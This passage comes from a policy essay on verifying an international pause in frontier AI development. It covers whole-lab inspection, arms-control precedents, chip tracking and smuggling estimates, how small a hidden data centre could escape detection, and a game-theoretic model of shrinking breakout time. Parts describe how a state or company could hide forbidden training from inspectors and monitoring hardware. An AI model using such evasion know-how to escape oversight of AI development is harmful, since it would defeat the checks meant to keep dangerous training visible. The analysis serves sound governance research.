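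Baker and colleagues give no timetable or total budget, but some of their figures indicate the scale. Replacing 4 million H100s that had inadequate security features would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. Adding secure devices that monitor chips from outside would probably be cheaper, although precise monitoring might require one for every chip. Baker and colleagues also cite $4.1 million in grants for such devices in 2024. A government that wanted verification to be ready could easily spend far more.

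### Inspectors inside the laboratory

Much of this technology is meant to protect the host's secrets. If states were willing to reveal more, they would need less of it, and Scher and Thiergart note that physical access can often replace a missing technical tool.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (August 2026) took this idea much further by proposing "whole-lab inspection". American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's frontier AI companies. They could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but not change them. They would also visit the data centres and question the staff.

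An inspector might start by asking what each of the largest computing jobs was for. If a team described its project as safety testing but discussed a better training method in its messages, the inspector could see the discrepancy. This access makes whole-lab inspection one of the few practical ways to enforce limits on research. Inspectors could also limit how long AI agents work without supervision, stop the agents from starting training runs, and restrict post-training to approved subjects such as medicine.

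AI Frontiers argues that inspections could begin now because companies already collect most of the necessary information. They keep logs of experiments and chip use, and most record their employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could use AI to search these records, then investigate anything suspicious themselves. On this view, the United States and China could slow down for years relying on human inspections while engineers developed better tools.

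Jeremie Harris is less confident about verification. He and his brother Edouard founded Gladstone AI, which wrote an assessment of catastrophic AI risk for the US government in 2024. They expect that a deadly AI accident could bring the American and Chinese presidents together to negotiate a halt. But Jeremie told the interviewer Liron Shapira that the United States lacks the technology to be confident that China had stopped.

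The two views are partly compatible. Whole-lab inspection could reveal a lot about a known company, whereas Harris wants confidence about an entire country, including its hidden sites. AI Frontiers proposes finding the hidden sites by tracking chips and electricity use and examining satellite images.

Even inside a known company, catching forbidden training would be harder than AI Frontiers suggests when it calls the task "largely trivial". Internal logs work well when managers want to know what their staff are doing. If a government ordered a violation, those managers could give the work to a trusted team that avoided the normal systems. The team would still need chips, so some chip time should be missing from the final account. Inspectors would therefore need good measurements of chip use as well as access to the company's messages.

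### What a rival could do with the information

States may refuse inspections even if the inspections would work. Rivals could save a lot of money by agreeing to build fewer weapons, yet they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring is the main obstacle. It has to reveal enough to prove compliance, but the same information can help an enemy attack. Often no level of openness is both sufficient and safe, so the rivals can't make a deal.

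One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. To rule out hidden weapons, United Nations inspectors needed access to places that were also important to Saddam Hussein's personal security. What they learned there could have helped the United States attack him.

Inspectors at AI facilities could expose a host to theft and sabotage as well as military attack. The severity of these risks depends on what the inspectors need to see.

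Model weights are the easiest secret to protect. Inspectors rarely need to see them, because a test can run inside a closed system that reports only yes or no. A thousand such answers take up 125 bytes, while a large model's weights can take up a terabyte. The remaining danger is that inspectors would learn the building's layout and routines. AI Frontiers suggests that if a country refused inspections, its rival could sabotage its chips or training runs. A host might reasonably worry that an inspector was preparing for such sabotage.

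Trade secrets are harder to protect, since a valuable training method may fit into a few kilobytes or an inspector's memory. AI Frontiers argues that whole-lab inspection would change little because companies already leak secrets. Employees move between firms and post discoveries on internal message boards, and foreign governments can bribe staff or break into networks.

That is a reasonable point, but stealing a few methods is different from reading a competitor's code every day. The country with the better methods would lose more from the exchange, and a secret project could use whatever the inspectors brought home. The loss would be smaller during a strict pause, when companies would have few new discoveries to reveal and could not use most of them.

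Military use is the hardest case. The same chips can train a forbidden model, analyse satellite photographs or plan a cyberattack. If the coalition exempts military data centres, a member can hide a forbidden project in one. If it inspects them, records of what the chips are doing might reveal military operations, as Vaynman and Volpe warn. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI data centres away from sensitive sites where possible. They think even five years of work would allow only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons.

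A partial solution would be to restrict military data centres to small groups of chips with slow links between them. This would make it difficult to train a new frontier model there, though the armed forces could still fine-tune an existing one. Inspectors could check the cables and seals without seeing any code, so they would learn little about how the armed forces used the chips.

### Covered warheads and running computers

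States have sometimes found ways to show that they are complying with a treaty without revealing too much. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy a class of missiles. Each side could station up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk still made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one. American inspectors could tell the two apart without entering the production halls. They watched the gate, measured what came out, and used an X-ray scanner to examine part of a missile inside its container.

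The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties (START) limited long-range nuclear weapons. Inspectors could choose a missile at a base and count the warheads on it, but the host could cover them first. This let inspectors see how many objects were under the covers without learning how the warheads worked. Under New START, the most recent of these treaties, inspectors could also use radiation detectors to confirm that an object the host had declared non-nuclear was in fact non-nuclear.

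AI Frontiers cites these visits as a precedent for whole-lab inspection. It argues that if inspectors could count warheads in Siberia and North Dakota, they can check work logs in Silicon Valley and Shenzhen. The visits show that bitter rivals can let each other's inspectors into very sensitive places. But START inspectors counted warheads without seeing their designs, which makes START a better precedent for counting chips and checking seals than for reading a laboratory's code, where the designs would be visible. START also shows that access can end abruptly. New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and did not resume before the treaty expired in February 2026.

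The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers an industry that also has many trade secrets. Its rules for "managed access" let a host lock away papers, cover equipment and log off computers before inspectors enter a sensitive area. The host can also limit inspectors to a certain number of rooms, which they choose at random. If the host hides something, it must make a reasonable effort to show in another way that it is complying. No member requested a challenge inspection, the kind meant for suspected violations, in the treaty's first 25 years, so members have little experience of how managed access would work in a real dispute.

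A data centre could use some of these rules. Its owner could cover the parts of the building unrelated to the agreement, and inspectors could choose servers at random. But logging off the computers would defeat the purpose of the inspection, which is to find out what the computers are doing. Inspectors need a way to examine the computing without seeing everything in it.

One option is Confidential Computing, a security feature of some AI chips. Both sides approve a test program in advance, the chip runs it on encrypted files, and only the result comes out. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic. The chip itself is the weak point. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's security technology. Independent researchers have often found such flaws, and a state that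 controlled the building and perhaps the chip's manufacturer would be a much more dangerous attacker than they are.

Another option is a jointly guarded computer room. The inspectors bring computers that they trust, and the host controls everything that leaves the room, including signals and storage devices. The computers run the agreed tests on the host's files and report the verdict. The inspectors don't have to trust the host's chips, but someone has to build the room and both sides have to accept it. This is probably the closest equivalent to the covered warhead, because each side can guard against what it fears most.

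A third possibility is a zero-knowledge proof, which can show mathematically that a computation followed a rule without revealing the data. In principle, neither side would have to trust the other's hardware. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) identifies the amount of computation required as the main problem. Re-running samples takes much less computation but gives only statistical confidence.

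Until such tools are ready, the simplest way to protect a secret is to stop using the chips. Under the MIRI draft, if inspectors could not adequately verify what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off. The inspectors would not need to see any code, weights or military data. But at a rental price of $2 an hour for each chip, leaving 10,000 H100s idle would cost about $175 million a year. A company might accept that loss if its government compensated it, but an army that relied on the chips might still refuse.

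## Finding a covert project

Inspectors can count, test or switch off only the chips they know about. The fourth premise is that members would find a covert project while they could still respond, so the first question is whether they would find it at all.

A covert project is forbidden AI work that a state or company hides from the other members. The term excludes open breaches, such as North Korea's expulsion of IAEA inspectors in December 2002, which nobody needs to detect. It also excludes work in a state that never joined, unless a member secretly pays for the work, which makes it that member's covert project. A state that never joined has broken no promise, and inspectors have no right to enter it.

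A wrong declaration may also be an honest mistake. Chips break, sit in warehouses and change hands. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, gives an example. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Reporters have suggested that the other 50,000 went to China. Nobody has proved this, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went there. An inspector who found a similar gap would not know at first whether it came from poor bookkeeping or a secret data centre.

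### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear fuel that Iraq had declared at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, and found nothing wrong. After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the United Nations gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Iraqi scientists had done some of the work at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the inspectors had no routine reason to enter.

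Intelligence agencies had missed most of it too. When the bombing began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear targets on their list, but inspectors later found more than twenty nuclear sites. The agencies missed them partly because Iraq had chosen an enrichment method that the United States had abandoned after the Second World War, so few analysts were looking for it. Two of the best clues came from people. A defector described the equipment, and American analysts found traces of enriched uranium on the clothes of hostages Iraq had held at Tuwaitha.

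The IAEA's agreement with Iraq covered all the country's nuclear material, declared or not. In practice, inspectors checked whether Iraq's declaration was correct but had little means of checking whether it was complete. The IAEA approved the Additional Protocol in 1997 to try to fix this. States that accept it must also report their uranium mines, some research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make parts for enrichment machines, and exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for traces of undeclared work. They can also visit other locations to resolve an inconsistency. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

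An AI coalition could copy much of this. Members could report chip factories, server exports and large electricity contracts as well as data centres, and inspectors could look for figures that don't match. But inspectors would have no equivalent of the wipe test, because a training run leaves no residue like the particles of enriched uranium that a laboratory can identify years later. They would have to find the chips, the site or someone who knew about the project.

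### Following the chips

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three problems. Members have to stop monitored chips from doing forbidden work, keep new chips from reaching unmonitored sites, and find chips that are already hidden. They compared eight proposals and found that most of the attention goes to chips already under monitoring.

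They expect that members could solve the first two problems, because as a last resort members could cut the power to a monitored site or stop making chips. The chip supply chain is unusually concentrated. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today. If members tracked every new chip from the factory onward, a covert project could use only chips that existed when the agreement began.

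Finding those is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a particular company and another 1.1 million to China. Some of the rest belong to smaller companies that investigators could probably identify, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. Investigators may also know who owns a chip but not where it is. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house about 15 percent of the chips, although it was looking only for large sites. An earlier Epoch AI catalogue covered only about 2 percent of the chips Nvidia had designed for sale in China.

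Sales records can mislead because some chips are smuggled. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, but Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. One of its two methods was to add up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers diverted, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjust the total for false allegations and unnoticed smuggling. The other was to multiply the number of dealers in China by their likely sales. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI guesses that about a quarter is noticed, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

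These smugglers were evading one country's export controls, and selling the chips is legal in China. Smuggling would be harder if both governments were tracking chips, unless one of them was behind it. Companies might also leave smuggled chips out of a declaration just to avoid punishment, so the coalition would probably need to offer an amnesty. The United States now also licenses exports to China of the H200, a more powerful relative of the H100, but the licence terms are difficult to audit once the chips arrive, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

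The AI Futures Project is more optimistic about Plan A. According to Astral Codex Ten, the project estimates that the American and Chinese governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most are in data centres that are too big and use too much electricity to hide. Investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of Nvidia, TSMC and other companies.

Governments could demand confidential records that Epoch AI has never seen, so they should do better than public researchers at finding chips. But nobody has tried this, and the 98.5 percent of chips that Plan A would find is a forecast. Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled chips alone comes to about 3 percent of the world's total, twice the share that Plan A would leave unfound.

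In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads AI Futures Project, estimates that about 99 percent of the computing power useful for AI progress would be in large data centres owned by big companies, so inspectors could mostly ignore laptops and small firms' servers. He calls the estimate "a bit uncertain". Even if it is right, a government could still fail to declare a large data centre.

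Ordinary computers would make a poor substitute for hidden AI chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful training run across scattered machines reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and even that run used AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, which no government could use in secret.

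### What the missing chips could train

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. If Plan A's investigators missed 1.5 percent of that, 300,000 would remain hidden. If all the computing power outside large data centres, Kokotajlo's 1 percent, went undeclared, 200,000 would be hidden.

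However, no single government could gather all the world's missing chips. The five largest American owners have 71 percent of the stock, according to Epoch AI, while China has about 2 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips. The table shows what hidden stocks of different sizes could do in 100 days if each H100-equivalent ran at half its peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second.

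| Hidden chips | H100-equivalents | Training in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% of China's stock | 30,000 | 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
| 1.5% of the five largest American owners' stock | 210,000 | 9 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
| 1.5% of the world's stock | 300,000 | 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
| All the chips smuggled into China (central estimate) | 660,000 | 2.9 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |

Even the smallest of these stocks could perform 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit for a new model, in less than a day. The second could hold more chips than the roughly 100,000 that Fithian thinks OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra. If the same percentage went undetected on both sides, the American side would also have seven times as much hidden computing power as China, which Chinese negotiators would probably notice.

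The table may understate the danger. An H100 can do almost 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> simpler, 8-bit operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, and developers can use these for some training. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that 27 million H100-equivalents could perform about 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations in 100 days, which is about two and a half times as much per chip as in the table.

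The stock is also growing quickly. The world's AI chips had 2.6 times as much peak computing power in mid-2026 as a year earlier, according to Epoch AI figures in a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). At that rate, 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would have grown to about 32 million by mid-2026, and a hidden 1.5 percent of that would be 480,000.

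Kokotajlo argues that covert projects only have to be kept too small to keep up with the monitored ones, not made impossible. This works while monitored companies keep improving their models, as they do in Plan A in the early 2030s. During a strict halt, or Plan A's second pause from 2035, even a slow covert project could eventually overtake everyone else.

A cheater would also need to know that its chips were well hidden, and the other members would need to know how many to look for. To notice that 1.5 percent of a country's chips are missing, inspectors must know the total at least that accurately. Outsiders do not know China's total that well. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.7 million H100-equivalents based on supply, including access to Western cloud services, and 2.8 million based on demand. The demand estimate assumes that 20 percent of the chips are in use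 at any moment. At 10 percent, the lowest share the article considers, the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30 percent, the highest, it would be 1.9 million. Factory records should give a much better count, but scrapped, broken and resold chips would still leave some error.

### Searching for the site

A covert project would have to bring many of its chips together to train a frontier model. Three hundred thousand H100s would draw about 300 megawatts, nearly half as much as Meta's "Prometheus" data centre in Ohio, which uses 691 megawatts according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Although Prometheus is a mixture of tents, rented space and conventional buildings, Epoch AI estimated its computing power from land-use maps, permits for gas turbines, and satellite and aerial pictures of its cooling equipment. But Meta wasn't trying to hide the site, and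 a secretive government would not publish the permits.

Smaller sites are harder to recognise. The first three columns below summarise Koopmanschap and Barten's findings. The last two show how long each site, again running at half speed, would take to reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and a much higher ceiling of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Can outsiders find it? | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> | Time to 10<sup>27</sup> |
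|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Probably, though a well-hidden site is possible | 6 hours | 8 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Usually, if nobody is hiding it | 2 days | 6 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | With difficulty, since it resembles other commercial buildings | 23 days | 63 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Hardly, since it has no distinctive outward sign | 8 months | Over 600 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten call the size at which a policy stops working its "breaking point". For hidden chips, they put it at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, or higher if the owner is actively concealing them. In a post announcing the paper, *Is a pause enforceable?* (2026), they suggest that every government policy may have such a point. The paper itself makes the narrower claim that, as the forbidden training runs get smaller, only the search for hidden chips becomes intractable, while tracking new chips and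 watching monitored ones get more expensive.

The evidence for the figure of 10,000 is thin. It comes mainly from a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. In its test, the program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones, but the test included only four smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

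Electricity records can narrow the search because data centres use a lot of power day and night, but so do smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines. Between 335 and 1,325 of the world's data centres use more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could visit the larger sites, but would struggle to visit all those above 0.1 megawatts. They would also need the electricity company to share its records, and a government running a covert project could withhold or falsify them. Aircraft can take more detailed pictures than satellites, but a government can close its airspace.

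A higher limit would therefore be easier to enforce. Among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, those by Anthony Aguirre and by Andrea Miotti and colleagues set the limit at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, a thousand times higher than MIRI's. A site of 10,000 chips, about as small as outsiders can reliably find, would need six years to break the higher limit but only two days to break MIRI's. Members could police the higher limit with satellites and sales records, but to enforce MIRI's they would also have to find sites that look ordinary from outside. However, the higher limit would permit models that MIRI considers too dangerous to build, and members would have to lower it as training methods improved.

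### People who might know

National intelligence agencies keep their abilities secret, so outsiders can't estimate how small a project the agencies would find. Their chance of finding a site would grow over time. If it were 20 percent each year, they would have about a two-in-three chance within five years. But five years might be too late, and the government hiding the project would learn from their mistakes.

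AI may also make the agencies' work harder. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that AI will make technical spying cheap but fill the information it collects with noise and disinformation, which would make human sources more important. But agencies are often reluctant to show what they have learned, because the evidence may reveal who supplied it.

A frontier project also needs some of the few people who know how to run very large training jobs. Their absence from public view can be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. AI companies already keep much of their research to themselves, so inspectors would learn more by asking where the leading researchers now work. Only two of the eight proposals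 that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include this kind of monitoring, which would intrude on the lives of many people who had done nothing wrong.

Inspectors could interview these researchers and check their accounts against travel and pay records, but the researchers may be too frightened to talk. When United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in 2002, many Iraqi scientists would not speak without a government official or a tape recorder in the room.

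Whistleblowers can come forward on their own, and five of the eight proposals would protect them. If a company is hiding a project from its own government, ordinary legal protection may be enough, because the employee can report it to the authorities. If the government is behind the project, the employee needs protection from its courts and police. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's secret nuclear site at Dimona, gave photographs of it to a British newspaper in 1986. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. The coalition would therefore need to offer a private way to report and a safe country for the whistleblower, and probably for the whole family.

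Insiders can reveal things that even very intrusive inspections miss. In 1995, after inspectors had searched Iraq for four years, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel defected to Jordan. He had run the country's weapons programmes, and Iraq soon handed over a huge collection of documents it had been hiding. Inspectors then learned of a 1990 plan to make a bomb quickly from the declared reactor fuel that the IAEA had been checking.

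Informants also lie. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the United States used his story to argue for war in 2003. In February of that year, United Nations inspectors visited the site he had described and found nothing to support his story. He later admitted that he had made it up. The coalition would also need to check accusations by inspecting the sites, but a founder's veto under the MIRI draft could prevent this.

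## How long a cheater needs, and why that time shrinks

Finding a covert project is useful only if the other members still have time to respond. The negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal faced the same problem and based the deal on that response time.

### Breakout time and the Iran deal

Breakout time is the time between starting forbidden work and gaining a decisive advantage from it. In the nuclear negotiations with Iran, it meant the time Iran would need to make enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. Before the deal, American officials estimated this at two to three months, and they wanted at least a year. To lengthen it, Iran agreed to remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium), give up 98 percent of its enriched uranium, and enrich to no more than 3.67 percent, compared with the roughly 90 percent needed for a bomb.

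Uranium enriched to 3.67 percent is far from usable in a weapon. The negotiators set the limit that low so that inspectors could detect an attempt to build a bomb and governments could respond before it succeeded. The response window is the part of the breakout time in which others can still find the work and respond effectively. If a cheater needs twelve months and other governments need two months to act, inspectors have ten months to find the project.

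The deal did not keep Iran a year away for long. The United States left it in 2018, Iran began exceeding its limits in 2019, and in 2023 an American defence official put the breakout time at about 12 days. Even if everyone had stayed, the limits on centrifuges would have begun to lapse after about ten years.

Some advocates of an AI pause would set its limit by estimating how long a well-funded team would need to get from the best permitted models to dangerous ones, then lowering the limit until that time was long enough. Such estimates are very uncertain, so a coalition that wanted at least one year might aim for three. It could gain time by allowing fewer chips, or by deleting the weights of the most capable unpublished models.

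This is a sensible way to choose a limit, but it is harder to apply to AI. Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, but nobody can measure how far a model is from being dangerous. The final stage of development may also be short, because capable models speed up research. In the scenario behind *Agreements Have a Clock*, AI takes 15 months to get halfway from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, and only three more to cover the second half. Similarly, enriching uranium to 20 percent takes about nine-tenths of the work of enriching it for a bomb, even though 20 percent looks far from that level.

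### What would deter a cheater

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan models a 36-month pause between two countries, one of which is six months behind the other. Both stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research, so the gap stays at six months. Either country may secretly resume development. If inspectors find the secret project in time, the other country resumes too, and the two race.

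The table shows what each outcome is worth to a country.

| | The other country pauses | The other country advances |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| It advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Gan assumes that survival is worth 1 to each country and that full control over the technology is worth another 4. The countries split that 4 equally if both pause or both advance their AI. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 to the country that advances.

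These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, but that depends on how dangerous a government thinks its own secret project would be. If it put the chance of catastrophe above 34 percent instead of at 20, and the other numbers stayed the same, even a successful breakout would be worth less to it than the pause. The government would then have no reason to cheat and would be in the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe.

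Inspectors can remove the incentive to cheat without catching every cheater. Cheating is worth 1.0 if inspectors find the project in time, because a race follows, and 3.2 if they don't. If they have a 32 percent chance of finding it in time, cheating is worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 on average, or about 2.5, which is no better than complying.

The model treats findings as random events that arrive at an average rate of *m* per month. Over a response window of *w* months, the chance of at least one finding is 1 − e<sup>−*mw*</sup>. This chance reaches 32 percent when *mw* equals ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383, where 2.2 is the difference between a successful breakout and a race, and 1.5 is the difference between a mutual pause and a race. Gan calls the result the breakout temptation. With a 12-month window, inspectors need to average only 0.383/12, or about 0.032, findings a month. At that rate, they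 would take an average of 31 months to find a project.

Each country gains 1.5 from the pause compared with a race, and will pay no more than that for monitoring. Gan assumes that monitoring at one finding a month would cost each country 27, so each will pay for at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings a month. At that rate, inspectors need a window of at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months to deter a cheater. If the window is shorter, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the pause is worth, and both countries would rather race.

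### Why the window shrinks

At the start of the pause, the follower is six months behind the leader but would need 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen models. The follower slows down as it gets closer because 81 percent of its initial progress comes from picking up the leader's methods. With less left to copy, it must rely on its own slower research.

If speeds were constant, the catch-up time would be ln(1 + *u*)/*δ*, where *δ* is the share of the remaining gap that copying closes each month and *u* is the ratio of copying to the follower's own research at the start. If copying initially supplies four-fifths of the follower's progress, *u* is 4 and catching up takes about twice as long as the original lag.

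AI models do not improve during the pause, but countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. Four times as much computing power only doubles the speed of research, so a country could do research twice as fast after one year and four times as fast after two. A follower that waits before cheating still has the same amount of research to do, but can finish it in less time.

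| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls below the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9. By month 24, inspectors could still deter a cheater, but both countries would prefer a race, worth 1.0, to paying for the inspections. This happens even though neither country has broken the agreement and the gap between their models has not changed since the first day.

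An inspection standard that worked at first could therefore fail later, even if no one changed it. Suppose the countries agree that inspectors must find any secret project within ten months. This is fast enough at the start, when a cheater needs 12 months to overtake the leader. A year later a cheater needs only 8.6 months, so inspectors could meet the standard and still find the project too late.

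A longer pause would also be safer, if it held. In Gan's simulations, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race. It falls to 27 percent with a 12-month mutual pause, 7 percent with 24 months and 2.3 percent with 36. Much of the benefit therefore comes after cooperation breaks down in the main example. These percentages assume that once one country gets through the dangerous period safely, the danger from the other ends too. If each country has to get through on its own, a 24-month pause leaves a 79 percent chance of catastrophe.

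In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. He works at AI Futures Project, whose Plan A has a five-year second pause, more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example.

### How far the date can move

The date of 18.9 months depends on what monitoring costs, how fast the leader can restart and how similar the two countries are.

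| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never starts |
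| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The leader expects 55 percent of control in a race | 10.8 |

With half-price monitoring, cooperation holds until the pause is nearly over. After month 31.8, a breakout would fail because the leader would restart on schedule before the cheater could catch up. A fixed end date therefore protects the last few months of a pause. A series of shorter pauses would provide this protection more often, but the countries would have to agree to each renewal.

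Requiring the follower to do as much safety research as the leader makes the pause more valuable. Gan estimates that it lowers the chance of catastrophe during cooperation from the assumed 10 percent to 6.8 percent, which raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting and the countries can spend more on inspections, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. The countries still benefit overall as long as monitoring costs rise by no more than 27 percent.

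A cheater needs less time when the rivals are similar in strength. A country with as much computing power as the leader, but six months behind, could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Neither country would agree to that much monitoring at the assumed price. At half the price, the pause could at least begin if catching up took 3.45 months or more, as it would here.

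If the two countries are exactly equal, a cheater is ahead from the first day, so whether an agreement can hold depends on how big a lead the cheater needs to win. If six months of progress is enough, no agreement is possible at the assumed price. If it takes 12 months, cooperation holds for about a year.

### An empty threat to restart

All this assumes that the leader would restart development after catching the follower. In the main example it would restart, because a race is worth 1.0 to the leader and waiting while the follower advances is worth 0.6. But those payoffs are based on a 40 percent chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and in Gan's own simulations the chance is 80 percent.

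At 80 percent, a race is worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 = −0.2. Waiting is worth at least −0.2, even if the follower's project is certain to end in catastrophe. The leader would therefore rather wait than restart. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring can deter it.

Safety research gradually makes a race less dangerous, and after 6.1 months the threat to respond to cheating by racing becomes credible. Cooperation then holds until month 10.4. Before month 6.1, the two countries would need some other reason to keep the pause, or a way to punish a cheater that is less dangerous than a race.

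The problem remains when Gan assumes a lower risk, with a 28 percent chance that a race leads to catastrophe. The threat to restart is credible from the beginning, but the pause is worth so little that the countries stop paying for enough monitoring almost immediately. If monitoring costs half as much, they keep paying for 5.3 months. Restarting seems to be a poor punishment because it hurts the country that uses it, and the stronger the reason for the pause, the more it hurts.

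### What the model leaves out

Gan presents the dates as results of chosen inputs, not as predictions of how long a treaty would last. No evidence supports the values of 1 for survival and 4 for control. The follower's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from a worked example by AI Futures Project, which relied on judgement. The model doesn't link the rate of 0.032 findings a month to any number of inspectors, cameras or satellites. Its monitoring cost includes money and staff but not the risk that inspectors will learn military secrets. It also assumes that every finding is true and public, so nobody has to decide whether an ambiguous gap in the records is a violation.

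Another important assumption is that the cheater wins once it passes the leader's frozen models. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes them, but then it has nobody left to copy and its own research is slow. The leader restarts on schedule in month 36 and still reaches the final level first, in month 39.6. The follower's temporary lead would be enough to win only if it could do something decisive with it, such as disabling the leader's data centres.

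The 32 percent figure is the chance of detection at which cheating stops being worthwhile on average, so a government that cheats anyway still has a 68 percent chance of success. To cut that to 10 percent within a 12-month window, inspectors would need a rate of about 0.19 findings a month, three and a half times the most that the countries would pay for. The lower rate might not deter a leader who likes to gamble or who thinks the project is better hidden than it is.

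The shrinking window itself is more convincing than any of the dates, because it requires only that chips accumulate while the models stand still.

### If nobody could detect cheating

The online essay *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* goes much further, arguing that no rational state can pause, however dangerous it thinks superintelligence is.

Rivals can often cooperate if they expect to meet again, because each can punish the other later for cheating now. The essay's first objection is that this may not hold in an AI race, because a state that gets far enough ahead could force its rivals to give in before they can punish it. A nuclear attack, by contrast, is obvious within minutes, and the victim can retaliate.

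The second objection is that forbidden research can look exactly like safety research or work on ordinary narrow AI until it produces the dangerous system. If so, inspectors could examine the research and be unable to tell that it was forbidden.

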